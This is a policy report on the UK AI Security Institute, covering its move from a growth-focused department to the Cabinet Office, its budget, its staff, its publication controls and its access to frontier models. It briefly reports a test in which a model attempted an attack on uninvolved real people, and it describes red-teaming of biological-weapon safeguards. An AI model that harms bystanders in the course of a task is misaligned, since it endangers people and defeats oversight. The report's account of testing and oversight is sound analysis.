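# The UK AI Security Institute inside a growth-oriented technology department

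## What the institute is and why its place in government matters

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research body inside the British government. It tests advanced AI models, mainly frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), for serious risks such as help with cyber-attacks or biological weapons, or behaviour that people cannot control. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government founded it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and placed it in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which was also responsible for growing the economy through AI. In July 2026 a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up DSIT and assigned the institute to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister.

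The choice of department matters more for the institute than for most public bodies. The institute has no legal powers of its own, so its work depends on the ministers who fund it and the companies that let it examine their models.

### What it does, and what it cannot do

*Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the policy paper in which the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology announced the institute, gave it three functions: evaluating advanced AI systems, doing basic safety research, and passing information between companies, governments and researchers. The institute's mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI.

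The institute's best-known work is pre-deployment testing, in which its staff examine a model before its developer releases it. One test measures how far a model gets through a simulated 32-step attack on a computer network. An early version of Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, was the first to complete all the steps, in three of ten attempts, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Repeating such tests on successive models shows how their abilities change over time. In *Artificial intelligence update* (2026), a statement to Parliament, AI minister Kanishka Narayan cited the institute's finding that the length of cyber tasks that models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024.

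Research is the second strand. The AI Security Institute's website lists work on safeguards (measures that prevent misuse of a model), alignment (whether a model behaves as people intend) and control (how people could oversee a model that does not behave as intended). The institute had more than 100 technical staff in mid-2026 and £66 million a year, and it could draw on over £15 million in grants for outside teams. It also gives away some of its testing software. The third strand is advice to government, ranging from briefings on new capabilities to detailed help with rules. For example, Narayan told Parliament that the institute would supply evidence for possible changes to cyber-security standards.

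The institute has no legal power to license a model, compel a developer to hand one over or stop a release. DSIT wrote in 2023 that the institute "is not a regulator", would not be responsible for release decisions and would not certify any system as safe. Access depended on the leading companies' pledge to give Sunak's government early sight of their models, and DSIT said it would seek the same for the institute.

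Events in September 2026 tested that pledge. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to the institute, although it gave comparable American bodies access, according to a Financial Times report summarised by TNW. Later that month, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described a second such refusal by Anthropic and a possible one by OpenAI. By 12 October the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models, after work with developers and the US government, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). Britain had negotiated this access and could not have compelled it. In the same announcement, Narayan told companies "do not release the system" if they could not adequately control the risks. This was only an appeal, because he had no licensing law to enforce it.

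The UK set up the institute to monitor risks but, unlike the European Union, has so far chosen not to regulate the development of frontier AI, as Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) point out in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of British AI regulation. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the handful of leading developers. In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* (2026), Ritchie argued that a Burnham government should keep that promise.

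### From taskforce to Cabinet Office

The institute grew out of a taskforce that Sunak's government announced in April 2023, with an initial £100 million. Besides its safety mission, the taskforce was meant to find uses for AI in public services and strengthen Britain's own AI capabilities. In November 2023, at a summit of governments and companies at Bletchley Park, Sunak announced the institute, which took over the safety work. The two jobs of promoting AI stayed in DSIT as policy functions. In a Munich speech in February 2025, Peter Kyle, Labour's technology secretary, gave the institute its present name, replacing "Safety" with "Security" (covered in ADS's *UK AI Security Institute established*).

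The government announced the move to the Cabinet Office on 21 July 2026 (MLex, *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry*, 2026). By November, the AI Security Institute's page on the government's website listed it as part of the Cabinet Office, though the institute's own site still carried DSIT's name.

### A legal basis, distance from ministers, and powers over companies

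The institute was a directorate within DSIT, which means a division of the department with no legal existence of its own, whose head reports through officials to a minister. An arm's-length body is more independent of ministers, who fund it and answer for it to Parliament but do not run it day to day. A body has a statutory footing when an Act of Parliament sets its existence, purpose or powers, so that only Parliament can remove them.

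People who want the institute to be "independent" often mean some mix of a legal basis, distance from ministers and powers over companies. A body can have any one of these without the others.

Parliament could give the institute a legal basis through a short Act that named it and fixed its purpose, but left its staff under a minister's orders and gave them no right to see AI models. Such an Act would make the institute hard to abolish but change little else.

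Governments can set up arm's-length agencies by administrative decision, without an Act of Parliament. Ministers also announced an agency of this kind in *Machinery of Government changes*, the UK government's fact sheet on the July 2026 reorganisation. The OneGov Delivery Agency is to run civil service recruitment, pensions and similar services within the Cabinet Office family, work that involves no authority over AI developers or similar companies.

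A team can help exercise legal powers without being at arm's length from ministers or a separate legal body. The Investment Security Unit, which the same reorganisation moved from the Cabinet Office to the business department, is a team of civil servants. It screens company takeovers for a minister, who can block a deal on national security grounds under a 2021 Act.

In an October 2026 speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) recalled the factory inspectorate of 1833, which began with four inspectors for thousands of mills. Parliament had already passed laws to protect child workers, Narayan said, but they achieved little because the state lacked the capability to enforce them. The institute has something closer to the opposite problem, since it has the expertise but no frontier AI law to enforce.

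Distance from ministers does not prevent conflicts of interest either. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds speculative research, has its own Act of Parliament and considerable freedom from ministers. Yet Chi Onwurah, the chair of the Commons science committee, complained of a "clear conflict of interest" there in a letter to Narayan, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026). ARIA's chair, Matt Clifford, had accepted a lobbying role with Anthropic and meant to keep both posts.

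### One minister, two jobs

The worry about the institute's place in government concerns a minister's conflicting responsibilities, rather than a general distrust of government. While the institute was part of DSIT, the same minister was answerable to Parliament for attracting AI investment and for a body whose job was to find faults in the investors' products.

DSIT's remit from its creation in 2023 was to drive economic growth, according to BCS's *All change in government departments for the tech sector*. From January 2025 the department also led the AI Opportunities Action Plan, the government's programme for raising growth through AI. It also housed a £500 million fund for investing in AI, according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition*. Suppose a developer is deciding whether to open a large research office in London, and the institute has just found that the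 safeguards on the developer's newest model are easy to break. The same minister has to weigh an obvious reason to announce the office against good reasons to publish the finding, which are less pleasant to act on.

Even if nobody orders a cover-up, officials who know what their minister hopes to announce may choose a milder word, wait a month or study something else. When growth and caution conflict, the minister can also settle the matter in private, and the case for caution may never reach anyone else. If separate departments held the two interests, the dispute could go up to the cabinet, where each side would have a minister to argue for it.

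In 2023 the government partly addressed this by keeping promotional work outside the institute, so its testers did not have to promote AI themselves. But the testing and promotional teams still answered to the same minister. DSIT wrote of evaluations "independent of commercial pressures", by which it meant independent of the developers, but it gave no equivalent assurance about pressure from ministers.

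Moving the institute changes where government balances growth against safety but does not fully separate them, because any government wants both. AI strategy and public-sector adoption moved to the Cabinet Office along with the institute, and Narayan holds posts in both the Cabinet Office and the business department. Companies also have leverage over the institute whichever department hosts it. A developer that dislikes a report can decline to submit its next model, and it could do the same to a fully independent body with no power to demand access. The Mythos 5.1 episode is therefore weak evidence about DSIT, especially since it came after the move was announced, Anthropic gave no public explanation, and British officials feared a protectionist turn among American firms.

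### The case for keeping it close

Defenders of the arrangement can point out that advice is useless if nobody with power reads it. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) noted that Jade Leung was an AI adviser to Keir Starmer, Burnham's predecessor as prime minister, while serving as the institute's chief technology officer. A scientist in a remote agency seldom has that kind of access, and the institute had it while it was still part of DSIT. Being inside government also helps with testing. Some evaluations need secret knowledge about weapons, which governments will not give to outsiders, and the institute gets priority use of publicly funded supercomputers.

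How much a department can help the institute depends on the department's own standing in government. The Institute for Government, a think tank that studies how Whitehall works, judged that DSIT at first struggled to influence the rest of government. It also warned that moving responsibilities around again would cause uncertainty and a loss of focus. That warning applies to any plan to move the institute out of DSIT.

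The other half of the defence is that promotion and testing are not really at odds. People and businesses will be slow to adopt a technology they do not trust, so a credible tester serves the growth programme. DSIT made this argument in 2023, when it wrote that safer AI would "pave the way for increased adoption", and Narayan repeated it in September 2026. The argument is sound over a span of years but weaker in the weeks around a product launch or an investment deal, when a bad result does immediate harm and any gain in public trust comes later. It also works only if the public believes that the tester would publish a bad result.

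### What harm would look like

A conflict of interest is a reason to look for harm, but any harm would have to show up in the institute's remit, publications, resources or advice.

A change of remit is the easiest to see and to misread. In 2023 DSIT named four areas for early tests: capabilities open to misuse, effects on society such as bias and manipulation, the strength of safeguards, and loss of control. Dropping one of these would be harm if a minister did it because the work irritated companies, but not if the institute's scientists did it because another body did the work better or newer models posed worse dangers. So the evidence has to include who made the decision and why.

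Withheld findings are harder to detect from outside. There are good reasons to withhold some of them, since a full account of how a model helps to make a pathogen would be dangerous, and DSIT promised only to share results "as appropriate". The worry is that a finding might be withheld or delayed because it would embarrass a company or a minister. At least one embarrassing finding has been published. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the institute's own tests, in which Anthropic's model attempted an attack on real people who had nothing to do with the exercise. The paper reflected badly on both the company and the institute, but a single example can't show that all such findings are published.

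Being slow to answer Parliament might also count, but less. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, a letter to the institute's director, Liam Byrne (2026) complained that his Commons committee had asked for a meeting in July and heard nothing definite until September. That period included the summer recess and the break-up of DSIT, so administrative confusion explains the delay at least as well as reluctance does.

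Funding and staff numbers can at least be measured. The 2023 government committed to keeping annual funding at the taskforce's 2024–25 level for the rest of the decade, provided the institute could show it still needed the money. A cut while spending on AI promotion rose would be a bad sign. Staff departures are harder to interpret, because AI companies recruit from the same small pool of specialists and would do so wherever the institute sat in government.

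Softened advice is the hardest of all to establish, and the best public evidence so far points the other way. On 29 November 2026 the institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), sent Burnham the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. His office published it the next day, and he read parts of it to a parliamentary committee. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the directors believed, though with great uncertainty, that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee them, and they saw "no reliable evidence" that present safety techniques would suffice for much more capable systems. This advice was not soft, but the directors gave it after the move to the Cabinet Office, so it doesn't show whether the institute softened its advice while it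 was in DSIT. The letter also supported a cause Burnham had already taken up, an international agreement on AI during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. Advice that threatened an investment the government badly wanted would be a stronger test, but officials normally give such advice in private.

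## How a department controls a directorate: orders, money, staff and publication

According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Burnham asked the institute to publish the directors' letter to him on the afternoon of 30 November 2026, the day he made his case for an international agreement on AI. The directors probably had little reason to object, since the request won their warning a much larger audience, but the decision was the prime minister's. A directorate has no board or charter of its own, so ministers and their officials decide its orders, budget, senior posts and announcements.

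While the institute was in DSIT, there were public records of ministers using some of these controls. They changed its name, ranked it among the department's goals and set its budget. The department also had controls that it is not known to have used against the institute, the most important of which was the power to hold back a report.

### From the minister down to the directors

The technology secretary answered to Parliament for everything DSIT did, including the institute's work. The permanent secretary, the department's most senior official, ranked below the minister and above the directors general, who ran groups of directorates. DSIT (2026) described this chain in its last accounting officer system statement, which sets out who answers for public money, a week before Burnham broke up the department. The institute's director was one level below a director general, who in June 2026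 was Oliver Ilott. His job covered emerging technology and AI in general.

A minister could have told the institute, through this chain, to spend more time helping banks adopt AI and less time probing new models for dangers. A meeting or an email would have been enough, with no need for an Act of Parliament, published order or vote. The Met Office and ARIA would have been harder to redirect, because each has its own accounting officer, who answers to Parliament for its money, and a framework document that records its remit. ARIA also has an independent board. The institute had none of these because it was part of the core department.

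DSIT could have given the institute more independence without changing its legal form. In its annual report for 2025–26, DSIT (2026) described two parts of the department as "functionally independent": the Government Office for Science, which advises on scientific questions, and the Regulatory Horizons Council, a committee that advises on regulation and new technology. The label may make little difference in practice, but DSIT evidently saw some use in it and did not apply it to the institute, which tested AI companies' products.

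Power over appointments was more spread out. The prime minister appoints and dismisses the technology secretary and approves the choice of permanent secretary. Departments normally hire directors by open competition, as DSIT did when it advertised for a new head of the institute in June 2026, in the AI Security Institute's *Director AISI*. Ilott was the official filling the vacancy. A minister could not simply sack a director over an awkward report, because the department's management handles dismissals of civil servants under employment rules. Moving an official to another post is easier. DSIT expected the new director to stay for at least three years, but said this bound neither side. Ilott left that summer to lead the new AI Taskforce, as Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026) reported.

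Before the new appointment, Adam Beaumont was the institute's interim director. He had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, according to his official biography, *Interim Director*. A temporary head is poorly placed to oppose a minister, though there is no sign that Beaumont needed to. The new director was to run policy, national security work and operations, and to share the leadership equally with a chief research officer in charge of the science. This gave scientists a share in leading the institute, but both leaders were in the same chain of command.

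The institute's chair and advisory board came from outside the civil service. In 2023 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology kept Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, as chair and gave the institute the taskforce's advisory board. According to the institute's website, the board's members included Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known researchers in AI. A minister would find it hard to ignore a public warning from someone of that standing. But the board's role was to advise, whereas ARIA's board oversees the agency.

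Ministers seem to fill the senior outside posts. In September 2026 Burnham and Narayan announced Jade Leung as the institute's new vice-chair (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). They did not state who formally made the appointment or who could end it. Narayan thanked Leung for building up the institute and establishing AI Growth Zones, areas where data centres get better access to power and help with planning permission. So for a time Leung, the institute's technology chief, also worked on the government's growth programme.

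Ministers used the chain of command most visibly to set priorities. Liz Kendall, who followed Kyle as technology secretary, told a select committee that her "first priority" was using science and technology to grow the economy, according to a UK Parliament transcript. In December 2025, after her arrival, DSIT adopted four new goals. The first was growth, and the institute's work fell under the third, "technology you can trust".

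DSIT tracked six indicators for growth, including the number of new start-ups worth over a billion dollars. It tracked only one for trust, the share of adults who report meeting potentially harmful content online, which nothing the institute found in a frontier model could change. None of the ten main risks DSIT listed in March 2026 concerned dangerous AI models or losing access to them, although one was failing to spot economically important technologies. These lists are weak evidence of neglect, since few official statistics on dangerous AI exist and the permanent secretary, Emran Mian, praised the institute at the front of the same report. Still, an ambitious official could tell from the lists which successes would get noticed.

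Ministers also described the institute's purpose in terms of growth. In the written answer *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Narayan said the institute worked with the national security community to ensure that AI "delivers on its potential for UK growth". This emphasis differs from the 2023 aim of minimising surprise, though it does not change what the institute tests.

The Civil Service Code gives the institute's staff some protection. It forbids them to "ignore inconvenient facts" when they advise ministers, but also to frustrate a policy once ministers have decided on it. A director could therefore insist on telling the minister that a model was dangerous, but could not keep running tests that the minister had decided to stop.

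### The budget

Parliament votes money to a department in very large sums. For 2026–27, DSIT asked for £15.2 billion of capital spending, the category that includes research. Less than half of one per cent of that reached the institute, and the department decided the amount within limits agreed with the Treasury.

DSIT allocated the institute £66 million for 2025–26. In October 2025 it published its research plans up to 2029–30 (DSIT, 2025). The table compares the institute's planned budget with those of ARIA and the National Measurement System, which funds the country's measurement laboratories.

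| Planned budget, £ million | 2025–26 | 2026–27 | 2027–28 | 2028–29 | 2029–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | 66 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| National Measurement System | 130 | 131 | 139 | 143 | 145 |
| ARIA | 184 | 220 | 300 | 300 | 400 |

The institute's £240 million for the four years from April 2026 was meant to "maintain current operations". It averaged £60 million a year, 9% less in cash than the £66 million of 2025–26. If prices rose by 2% a year, the £60 million of 2029–30 would buy about 16% less than the 2025–26 budget did. DSIT's research budget as a whole was due to grow faster than prices. In mid-2026, after the lower planned figure had come into effect, the institute's website still gave its budget as £66 million a year. Either the page was out of date or the institute had received more money.

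A budget that shrinks while spending on AI promotion rises is one of the warning signs of harm, and DSIT's plan fits that description. This does not prove that ministers wanted a weaker institute, since a new body may have start-up costs that later fall away, and the institute's technical staff had been growing. The founding paper also does not show whether £60 million broke the 2023 pledge to maintain the taskforce's 2024–25 funding, because the government put no figure on that level. But the department was not short of money, so keeping the institute at £66 million was more a matter of priorities than of means. The National Audit Office's *DSIT overview 2024-25* (2025) reports that the department spent £735.5 million less than its estimate in 2024–25. That underspend was more than eleven times the institute's budget for the following year.

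The institute's money was also part of the growth programme. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* counted the £240 million within the £2 billion set aside for the AI Opportunities Action Plan. One of the plan's 50 recommendations was to "support and grow" the institute. The government's response, DSIT's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), accepted this and left the amount to the spending reviews. DSIT's annual report then listed the £240 million under growth and prosperity but described the institute's results under trust. Being in the plan probably helped the institute, because a minister who cut its funding would have been cutting the government's flagship programme. But it also meant that ministers could judge the institute by that programme's aims.

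DSIT reserved the right to change its allocations between spending reviews. It could move money from one year to another, reassign underspends and "deprioritise investment that is not delivering the outcomes expected". It intended to put more into work that would "drive growth or deliver impact", and it called its published figures a guide. It promised to look for chances to raise ARIA's allocation but made no such promise to the institute. A minister could therefore have taken £10 million from the institute and presented this as routine management, with no separate vote. The cut might also have been hard to spot afterwards, since the spending chart in DSIT's annual report has no entry for the institute. The £66 million is what DSIT planned to spend in 2025–26, and actual spending may have differed.

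The permanent secretary is personally accountable to Parliament for the proper use of public money, which makes the role a partial check on ministers. If a minister insists on spending that the permanent secretary considers improper or poor value, the permanent secretary can demand a written instruction, which the government normally publishes. This guards against wasteful or irregular spending, but not against trimming a research programme, which a minister could usually do without any public written record.

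The institute had left DSIT by the time of the 2026 Budget, and the chancellor decided whether it got extra money. On 24 October, HM Treasury promised it an additional £120 million in *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The Budget followed on 28 October, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The Treasury did not specify what period the money would cover. If it were spread evenly over three years, it would raise the annual budget from £60 million to £100 million.

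A month later the Prime Minister's Office gave a larger figure, counting £500 million from the Budget for frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defence and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, on top of £200 million from the last spending review. It didn't break down either sum. The institute's £120 million is probably part of the £500 million, because the institute's job is to test frontier AI. That would make it just under a quarter of the total from the Budget. The earlier £200 million can't simply be the institute's settlement, which was £240 million.

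The Treasury justified the extra money partly on economic grounds, arguing that the security package would give "investors and innovators confidence to build here" and help businesses and public services to adopt AI. A minister focused on growth may well therefore spend more on testing, as this one did.

### Staff, pay and recruitment

The institute had about 200 staff in June 2026, more than 100 of them technical. The staff were on DSIT's payroll, which gave the department a say over how many people the institute could hire and what it could pay them.

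The institute advertised for a director on £100,000 to £162,500 a year, and its *Research Scientist, AISI* advertisement offered £85,000 to £135,000. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) pointed out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute paid less than private companies, though they judged that it had recruited very well. A department could weaken such a body without announcing any cut if it froze salaries while private companies raised theirs.

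Slow hiring was another obstacle. Specialists in frontier AI expect to start work about a week after applying, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). The Commission enforces fair and open competition for civil service jobs, but the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act allows it to make exceptions where the needs of the civil service justify them. The institute asked the Commission for help in 2024.

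The two bodies piloted what the Commission calls "Class Approvals". The Commission allowed the institute to make a small number of appointments without the usual competition, provided the jobs were of an agreed type and the candidates passed technical and behavioural interviews. The institute reported on how it used the permission. Once satisfied, the Commission expanded the pilot and raised DSIT's allowance for such appointments. It has since offered the same approach to other organisations.

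The institute filled some of its most important jobs by this route. The Civil Service Commission's *Class Bulk Appointees April September 2025* (2025) lists the institute's head of alignment and its head of testing, who was appointed for 24 months. The Commission publishes the names of senior appointees every six months but leaves some out for confidentiality.

The special permission helped the institute grow, but it also gave the department another control. DSIT held the allowance and could in principle have used more of it for other teams. It could also have let a troublesome team leader's two-year appointment lapse. There is no public evidence that DSIT did either. The institute's leaders also took part in choosing its staff. When DSIT advertised for a deputy director of the research unit, Beaumont chaired the selection panel, which included senior people from elsewhere in the department.

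Many of the institute's senior people came from the companies whose models it tests. Leung had led the governance team at OpenAI. Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist, and Chris Summerfield, the research director, had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. In 2023 DSIT was also working on arrangements for companies to lend staff to the institute. Testers who have built similar models know where to look for faults and can talk to developers as equals. They may also have friends at those companies, or hope to work there again when a two-year appointment ends.

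### Deciding what to publish and when

The institute's researchers are civil servants, so they need permission to publish material drawn from their official work. In 2023 DSIT promised to share results "as appropriate", which did not commit it to publishing every result or to meeting any deadline. By DSIT's count, the institute had tested more than 30 advanced models by 2026, but the founding paper did not require a public report on each.

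Commercial confidentiality is also a legitimate reason for secrecy, because developers show the institute unreleased products under agreements that can restrict what it publishes. Either security or confidentiality could also be used to justify withholding an embarrassing result. A minister's office could ask to see a draft, suggest that a passage was too sensitive, or propose waiting until after an investment summit. Only internal correspondence would show whether anything like this had happened.

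Ministers have chosen when to release news about the institute. Kyle announced its new name in his Munich speech and did not write to Onwurah's committee about it until ten days later (Kyle, 2025). In October 2026 Narayan announced that the institute was testing the newest models, in a speech publicised by the Cabinet Office. Burnham's request followed in November. In each case a minister used the institute's work or reputation to support a government message. None of these cases involved suppressing a finding, and Burnham's had the opposite effect. But the institute relies on ministers for its biggest announcements, and they may be keener to announce some results than others.

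### What Parliament, auditors and the public can find out

Select committees can call ministers and officials to give evidence. By convention, officials appear on behalf of their minister, so a director of the institute can explain its findings to MPs but is not free to attack the minister's policy. DSIT noted an exception for officials in charge of major projects, who answer directly to Parliament for them.

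Committees also get information by letter, often after ministers have made the decision. Kyle's letter about the name was one example. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Correspondence from Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2025) records that the technology secretary wrote to the committee on 30 October 2025 about the research budgets DSIT published that day. The committee put the letter on its website the following week. MPs could then question the institute's £60 million a year, but they had no separate vote on it. A committee that wants to hear from the institute itself may have to wait, as Byrne's committee did.

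The National Audit Office, which audits government spending for Parliament, checks DSIT's accounts and can investigate whether particular programmes give value for money. Its 2024–25 overview covered a department with a budget of about £16 billion, of which the institute is a very small part. It could choose to examine the institute more closely, for instance to see whether it ran its tests efficiently. By law, however, its value-for-money studies may not question the merits of a policy, such as a minister's wish for fewer tests.

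Members of the public can ask for the institute's records under the Freedom of Information Act, which covers government departments but not ARIA. The Act has exemptions for national security, information supplied in confidence, commercial interests and policy that is still being made. Much of what the institute holds falls under at least one of them. For most of these exemptions, officials must also weigh the public interest in disclosure, so they may have to release information even when an exemption applies. Someone whose request is refused can complain to the Information Commissioner, whose office was one of DSIT's own arm's-length bodies but has legal powers to order disclosure.

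## How the growth plan and company agreements tied testing to promotion

Within days of Labour's election victory in July 2024, the new government asked Matt Clifford to write a plan for using AI to raise growth. Clifford chaired ARIA, the research funding agency, and later accepted the Anthropic role that drew Onwurah's complaint. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said commissioning the plan was one of his first acts in office. DSIT published it as the AI Opportunities Action Plan on 13 January 2025.

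The growth plan made the institute part of a programme for economic growth. Over the following year DSIT signed agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, three of the companies whose models the institute tests. Each agreement covered both testing and the use of the company's products in public services.

### What Clifford wanted from the institute

Clifford's 50 recommendations came in three groups. The first dealt with computing power, data, skills and regulation, the second with getting public services and businesses to use AI, and the third with building British companies that could compete at the frontier. He advised ministers to "be on the side of innovators" and wanted Britain to be "the best state partner to those building frontier AI". He thought investing too little was much riskier than investing too much.

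Clifford named the institute in three recommendations. In number 23, he asked the government to keep supporting and enlarging it so that it could do more research on testing models, the basic science of safety and society's resilience to harm from AI. He pointed out that it was the first safety institute to test frontier models before release, and that this brought Britain influence abroad. In number 29, on assurance (checking that AI products work as their makers claim), he proposed expanding the institute's grants for outside safety research. In number 20, he suggested a government headhunting team for elite AI researchers, who might join the institute, a British company or "UK Sovereign AI", a new unit that would invest in AI companies and make deals with them.

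In Recommendation 23, Clifford also said the government should quickly clarify how it would regulate frontier models, and that any rules should preserve the "capability, trust and collaboration" the institute had built up. This makes practical sense, because companies that resent their examiner will probably hand over the minimum. But it also gives the companies some influence over the law, because if preserving their trust is a top priority, they can object to a proposed rule by warning that it would damage that trust.

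### What DSIT promised and what it reported

The government agreed to 47 of the recommendations in full and two in part. It answered the remaining one, on copyright, by pointing to a consultation. DSIT was responsible for much of the work. It had to write a long-term strategy for computing power, at least double the capacity of the public computers reserved for AI research, and set up the first AI Growth Zone, at Culham in Oxfordshire. It also had to build a National Data Library and help the rest of government buy and try out AI tools. Kyle created an AI Opportunities Unit inside the department to track progress and report to him.

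On recommendation 23, DSIT left the institute's funding to be decided in the spending reviews and said it intended to make the institute a statutory body. It also promised to consult on a law covering the most powerful models, which would provide "regulatory certainty to help kickstart growth" and protect the public from critical risks. DSIT promised only to "seek to prioritise" more money for the grants and gave no figure.

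In a January 2026 progress report, DSIT counted 38 of the 50 actions as met. It had set up the Sovereign AI Unit and designated five AI Growth Zones, which it credited with £28.2 billion of investment and more than 15,000 jobs. DSIT also listed the institute's funding and model tests, ten papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and a study in the journal *Science* of how AI persuades people. A new government recruitment team, with staff from companies such as X and Google DeepMind, had helped the institute hire its technical staff.

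The institute had gained from its place in the plan. But DSIT was assessing its own work, and it measured the institute mainly by activity. DSIT did not say how many faults the institute had found, or how often a company had changed or delayed a product as a result. It also left the promised consultation on a frontier AI law out of its account of the year's safety work.

### Where safety and growth agree, and where they part

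DSIT called safe and trusted AI "a precondition for growth" in the progress report. Liz Kendall, by then technology secretary, wrote in the foreword that Britain would succeed only if people had confidence that the technology was safe. Clifford had made a similar case a year earlier. He cited as precedents the growth of Britain's cyber-security industry and the help that financial technology start-ups had received from the regulatory sandbox, which lets companies try out new products under a regulator's supervision.

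The argument depends on a chain of events in which the institute finds a fault, the developer repairs it, people trust AI more and so use it more, and the economy grows.

Decent evidence supports the first two links. In an account of its work with the institute in 2025, OpenAI described how the institute's specialists attacked the safeguards meant to stop the company's products from helping anyone make a biological weapon. OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, and the specialists tried again. This continued from May until the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. The public got better-protected products, and OpenAI was able to launch them. Safety and growth need not conflict when a developer can fix a fault before its launch date.

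The link from testing to trust is weaker. A hospital manager considering an AI scheduling tool probably worries about mistakes and patient confidentiality, and testing whether the model helps terrorists doesn't address either concern. The assurance work that Clifford recommended is closer to what such a buyer needs. DSIT financed some of that work separately, through an £11 million fund and a measurement centre at the National Physical Laboratory. The institute's main contribution to growth may be to help prevent a disaster that would turn the public against AI. That would be very valuable, but a minister can't use a disaster that didn't happen as evidence of the institute's success.

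The institute also lacks a power held by the regulator that ran the sandbox in Clifford's financial precedent. That regulator could refuse a company permission to do business, so customers had some reason to trust the companies it let through.

Public confidence can also rise without any improvement in safety. A minister who values the institute because it reassures people gets the same short-term benefit from a mistaken all-clear as from a correct one. An accurate warning makes the minister's job harder, at least until someone fixes the problem.

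Suppose the institute finds, a week before a launch, that a model's safeguards fail and will take two months to repair. The developer would lose two months of sales to its rivals, and a minister who had just announced that developer's new data centre would be embarrassed. The benefit of a more trustworthy industry would go to every AI company, the public and later ministers. So even if testing is good for growth overall, the people who can press for a quieter report may be the ones a frank report would harm. The conflict is sharper if nobody knows how to repair the fault, because the finding is then bad news for the growth programme and doesn't lead to a better product.

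### How the institute gets models

Anyone can examine a released model by paying to use it, but the institute needs the developer's help to test a model before release or in more depth. OpenAI supplied prototypes and information about how its systems worked, and staff from the two organisations met about once a week in the months before GPT-5. Anthropic let the institute test Mythos 5 without the cyber safeguards it puts on its general-release models, so that testers could see what the model itself could do.

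A developer can therefore weaken a test without refusing it. It can hand over the model only a few days before launch, leave the safeguards on, or decline to explain the design. Before 2026, none of the government's published agreements with the three companies set a minimum period for testing or listed what the institute must receive.

Anthropic's first known refusal came in September 2026. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, and Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reported that the company had not previously left the institute out of pre-release testing. Two weeks later it emerged that the American government was involved in what had at first looked like the company's own choice.

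The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until the US government had tested them, according to Stan (2026) in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, which drew on reporting by Politico. A senior American official said the aim was to make sure US systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners, and explained the policy by saying "because they're American companies". A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg.

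Anthropic had announced that Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of American organisations and that it was working with the US government to widen access. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, acknowledged that his staff did not have the model. Kelly said Anthropic had refused access a second time that month, but Mythos 5.1 is the only withheld model identified by name.

The restriction left the institute without early access for about a month, which is a long time when companies release new models so often. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). American developers could again give the institute early access without defying their own government.

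The episode showed that the institute needs the consent of the American government as well as the companies. Cavanaugh and Camilleri wrote in November that the institute's way of working, built around early access to the best models, had been "under threat". They saw a chance for it to prove its value beyond its relationships with the frontier companies.

A British law could require companies to submit their models for testing, but ministers fear the consequences. On 6 December 2026, Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected calls for compulsory independent testing of advanced models. He argued that most frontier development takes place in the United States and China, and that a law passed by Britain alone could restrict its access to foreign technology, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). The risk is real, particularly if the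 United States forbids what Britain requires. But the growth programme also affects testing, because the more the economy and public services rely on foreign models, the more the government has to lose by insisting on examining them first.

### The agreement with Anthropic, February 2025

Each of the three agreements is a memorandum of understanding, a statement of intentions with no legal force. Kyle and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the first on 13 February 2025, a month after the Action Plan appeared.

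In the *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), the UK government and Anthropic agreed to explore how AI could help people find government information and use public services online. Anthropic presented this as a job for its model, Claude. The two also hoped to work together on scientific research, supplies and infrastructure for advanced AI, and support for start-ups and universities. Anthropic would share data on how people use its models at work, to help the government understand AI's effect on the economy. Neither side promised a sum of money.

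DSIT and Anthropic said they would continue their existing research with the institute on the capabilities and security risks of AI systems, and would work to reduce those risks "to enable the significant AI opportunities". Anthropic did not commit to submitting any particular model for testing, or to doing so before release.

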